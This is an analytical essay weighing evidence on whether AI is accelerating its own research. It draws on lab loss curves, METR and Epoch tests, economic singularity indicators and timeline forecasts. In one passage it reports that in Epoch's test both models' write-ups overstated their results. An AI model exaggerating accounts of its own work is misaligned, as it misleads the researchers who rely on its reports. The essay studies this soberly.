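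OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to its newest models. The LessWrong user gw (2026) expands on this explanation in *gw's Shortform*, saying that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of ordinary human research at once. The timing fits, because OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research.

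Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the later models might look worse than they are if OpenAI did not correct for the change.

Even an accurate loss curve leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained this drawback in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to OpenAI that included Anthropic's own curve. He noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. AI was therefore improving quickly while the loss curve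 was flat, so the sevenfold figure greatly overstates how much overall AI progress has accelerated.

### The run of mathematical results

Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once loss reached about 0.76. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and it withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them.

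*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, examines the 100 open mathematics problems that papers mention most. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

This is a real acceleration in research, and anyone can see it without access to a company's private data. It is harder to say whether AI research can speed up in the same way. A model can cheaply attempt thousands of mathematical problems, fail at nine out of ten and let a computer check the rest, but researchers have to test a new training method, which takes expensive chips and sometimes months. Pachocki accepts that AI research relies more on experiments, but points out that researchers have often missed simple insights for years. He thinks a similar burst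 of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

### Research that AI can't yet do alone

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested something close to this in October 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores don't show whether they could have invented it.

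Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that researchers had answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, but the agents failed at judging what counts as a good answer, and better programming ability might not fix that.

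METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value below that budget, and the human is above it. METR measured it using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1 percent cut took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. Given up to $10,000 a run, the best agent cut the time by about 1.5 percent, which would have cost about $3,750 in human work. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300 (The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*). The best models in that test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are now several releases old.

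The writer Ramez Naam makes a broader complaint about benchmarks. A common measure of progress is how long a task AI can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a human would need. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of how OpenAI and Google staff use AI show much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. He also argues that task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasters had projected. Benchmarks favour work that a program can mark right or wrong, and much research can't be marked that way. METR's own staff partly agree. The full title of a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

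These failures don't contradict the doubling at Anthropic. Staff there told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous work still plays a small part, though that may soon change. A researcher who hands the programming to AI can go twice as fast even if the AI would never have had the researcher's idea. An intelligence explosion needs more, because as long as people supply the ideas, their number and speed limit the pace.

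### Why a faster pace is not yet a loop

A single measurement of the pace of AI research can't show whether the research has become a self-sustaining loop, because that depends on how the pace changes afterwards. The table uses invented figures and starts each case at twice the old pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic.

| How AI's help develops (invented figures) | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
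|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lasting boost | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each yearly gain in pace is half the last | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.9 |
| Each yearly gain in pace is double the last | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Only the last row describes an explosion, which corresponds to an exponent above 1 in the growth equation. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that recent models were below the threshold for such growth but getting closer to it.

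AI progress has sped up before without a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own research. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models. Their new method used much more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, and AI did little of the research behind it. On the fourth measure, which gave models five attempts at writing code and no outside tools, progress continued at its earlier pace. METR similarly thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

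METR saw no sign of a serious shortage of ideas, chips or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. If that is right, the middle row of the table is less likely. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its final view. Anthropic removed the analysis of those bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders have little evidence on the question where they most need it.

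### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus tested whether something similar was happening in the economy, where the data are public. He reasoned that if information technology were about to make growth take off, several statistics should already be moving in particular directions. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* updates his analysis every month and lists six tests from the 2021 version of his paper.

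| Nordhaus's test | Why a singularity should produce it | Stanford's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can readily replace labour | Otherwise scarce workers hold back output | Dropped, hard to estimate regularly |
| Productivity growth rises | Better technology speeds up further improvement | Kept |
| The capital share rises | Machines do more of the work, so their owners receive more of the income | Kept |
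| Capital grows faster than output | Machines build up rapidly | Dropped, could move either way |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Computers and software drive the change | Kept |
| More productivity growth escapes the official statistics | Free or much better digital goods barely count in GDP | Dropped for now, no regular data |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near because his tests gave mixed results. Productivity growth, the most direct test, had been slowing. The shares of capital and information capital were rising, but too slowly to reach the threshold soon.

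The ratio of capital to output is not much use as a warning because it could rise or fall on the way to a singularity, so Stanford had a good reason to drop it. Early on, companies may build huge data centres before those centres produce much, which would push the ratio up. Later, each machine might produce so much that the ratio falls.

Losing the first test matters more because whether machines can replace workers across the economy is one of the central questions in the dispute, and Jones and Tonetti's weak-link models depend on the answer. The remaining indicators can detect such replacement only after it has begun to change incomes or output.

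### Twelve indicators in July 2026

Stanford added its own measures. One of them, the network-adjusted capital share, is the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to the owners of capital instead of to workers, counted across the whole supply chain. In electronics, a share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making machines with no human labour at any stage. These are the ratings in the edition of July 1, 2026.

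| Indicator | Rating |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth (output growth that more labour and capital don't explain) | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Capital share of income | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral |
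| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |

Stanford sees no decisive evidence of transformation in these twelve figures, though none of them is evidence against it. The two strong ratings are weaker than they sound because of how Stanford assigns them.

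For each indicator, Stanford fits a trend to the data up to 2019, mostly from 1997 onwards. It then simulates what the indicator might have done since if it had stayed around its 2010 level, with the usual random ups and downs. A value higher than 95 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild, and one in the lowest fifth as contradictory. Because the baseline is the 2010 level, an indicator that has kept rising since then can be rated strong without any recent change in its trend. This is true of both strong indicators, each of which, according to Stanford, "continues its historical upward trend".

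The capital share was therefore rising well before ChatGPT, so current AI can't have caused most of the rise. Other possible causes are globalisation, housing and the market power of large firms. Stanford chose this rule because a slow, persistent trend could still be part of a transformation. However, the rule doesn't detect a break in the trend.

Even if nothing had changed since 2010, about one indicator in five, or two or three of the twelve, should rate mild or strong by chance. Stanford has six. The excess is suggestive, but several indicators overlap, such as the three on software and information equipment, so the six aren't all separate pieces of evidence.

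### What interest rates and investment imply

Interest rates are different from the other indicators because they respond to what people expect. Somebody who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today, and lenders then demand more interest. Economists often write this as:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption

Here θ (theta) measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent and θ is 1, expected growth of 2 percent a year gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 20 percent gives 21 percent.

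Even a modest belief in explosive growth should therefore be visible in interest rates. Ignoring risk, if investors saw a one-in-five chance of growth jumping from 2 to 20 percent in five years' time, the average rate on a ten-year bond would rise by about 1.8 percentage points. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* describes real rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. It used the same description in an earlier edition, when it rated them neutral, and in July, when it rated them mild. The change may therefore be very small, and heavy government borrowing could also explain it.

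The bond market is useful evidence against the claim that most investors expect a singularity, but it is less useful for judging whether one is coming. Bond buyers may not have thought about it, or may expect the gains to go to a few owners of AI companies. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI also have a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down.

Investors in shares have been far more enthusiastic, at least until recently. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November when it went public, the largest stock market debut in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Xinhua reported that the chipmaker Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Yet an index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. A high share price implies large profits for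 one company, but the rest of the economy could still grow at an ordinary rate. Building data centres also adds to GDP and electricity use, even if the AI they run never makes anyone more productive.

The revenue of the leading AI companies seems to be accelerating. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But Todd also shows that OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rises.

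In a hypothetical example, one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. The real test is whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it is the larger company.

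### Can slow growth refute a claim about laboratories?

Ordinary GDP growth in 2026 is strong evidence that an economic singularity has not begun. It is very little help in judging whether AI is speeding up AI research, because the leading companies' research is a tiny part of the economy and could double in pace without visibly affecting national productivity.

The Stanford figures are also too early to test the recent acceleration, which METR says began in October 2025. Stanford averages each indicator over a year, so the values in its July 2026 edition still include months before then.

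But advocates shouldn't get unlimited time for faster growth to appear, because a theory that is compatible with normal growth for any number of years predicts nothing about the economy. Electricity took about four decades to transform factories and armed forces. Computers were faster, with American productivity growth picking up in the mid-1990s, eight or nine years after Robert Solow complained that computers weren't showing up in the productivity statistics.

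The right lag depends on what a forecaster claims. Someone who expects AI to do nearly every job better than people by 2028 can't also assume a lag as long as electricity's, since such an AI could do much of the work of installing and adapting itself. Allowing about ten years after AI can do most desk work seems generous. If productivity growth were still normal then, the economic version of the singularity would look very doubtful, and the bottleneck argument would look right.

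Growth can also accelerate for years before the change is clear in economic statistics. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI adds 0.2 percentage points to growth in its first year and that the addition doubles every year. In the fourth year it adds 1.6 points, which a good year or a recession could easily hide. In the fifth it adds 3.2, and in the seventh nearly 13. Someone waiting for clear proof in GDP would get it only two or three years before growth was far outside its normal range.

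### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its contributors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, the earliest forecast among them gave a 50 percent chance of it arriving before 2029. The contributors' estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW.

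In a post that thezvi quotes, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal automation figures and projects that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

These forecasts depend partly on the measurements. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so if that estimate is too high, the forecast is probably too early. The forecasts also moved by more than a year in response to a few months of evidence, which suggests they could move back. They still deserve attention, but Daniel Kokotajlo has predicted AI's abilities better than its effects on society, which is a reason to trust the new dates more for laboratories than for the economy.

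### Measurements that would separate the positions

Repeating METR's assessment over several generations of models would help most, but METR would have to use the same method each time and publish more of its evidence. If the pace at Anthropic rises from two to four times the old pace and keeps rising, without much faster growth in chips or staff, the case for a loop becomes strong. If it stays near two, AI is a very good research tool.

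The next reading will be harder to interpret because Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen safeguards. It also moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work. If all progress stopped for six weeks, a company working at twice its old pace would appear, over a full year, to be working at about 1.8 times its old pace. Smaller-scale research has continued, so the distortion should be smaller, but assessors will have to allow for it.

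Companies could also publish how much better their algorithms get when computing power stays fixed. Some algorithms help only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company that compared methods years apart would credit its researchers with gains that partly came from bigger computers, and those gains would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing. Davidson guesses that companies compare methods every few months, which would make the error small, and asks them to release the data so that others can check.

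Controlled trials would be better than polls on Slack. A company could give its newest model to randomly chosen research teams a few months before other teams and compare what the two groups achieve. Epoch AI could repeat its test with training methods too recent to be in any model's training data. If a model then matched the human method, that would show it can supply ideas as well as code. If companies reported how long each round of improvement takes, as Ord proposes, the reports would show whether the rounds are getting shorter.

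Pachocki wants the industry to adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, while Kaplan prefers tests of finished models, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. Loss and finished-model scores are most useful together for deciding whether there is a loop, because a company could improve either one for a while by moving effort from the other.

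If AI and robots began to build chips and computers with less and less human labour, the network-adjusted capital share in electronics should rise before GDP does, so it may be an early sign of an economic speed-up. In July 2026, that share was flat or falling slightly.
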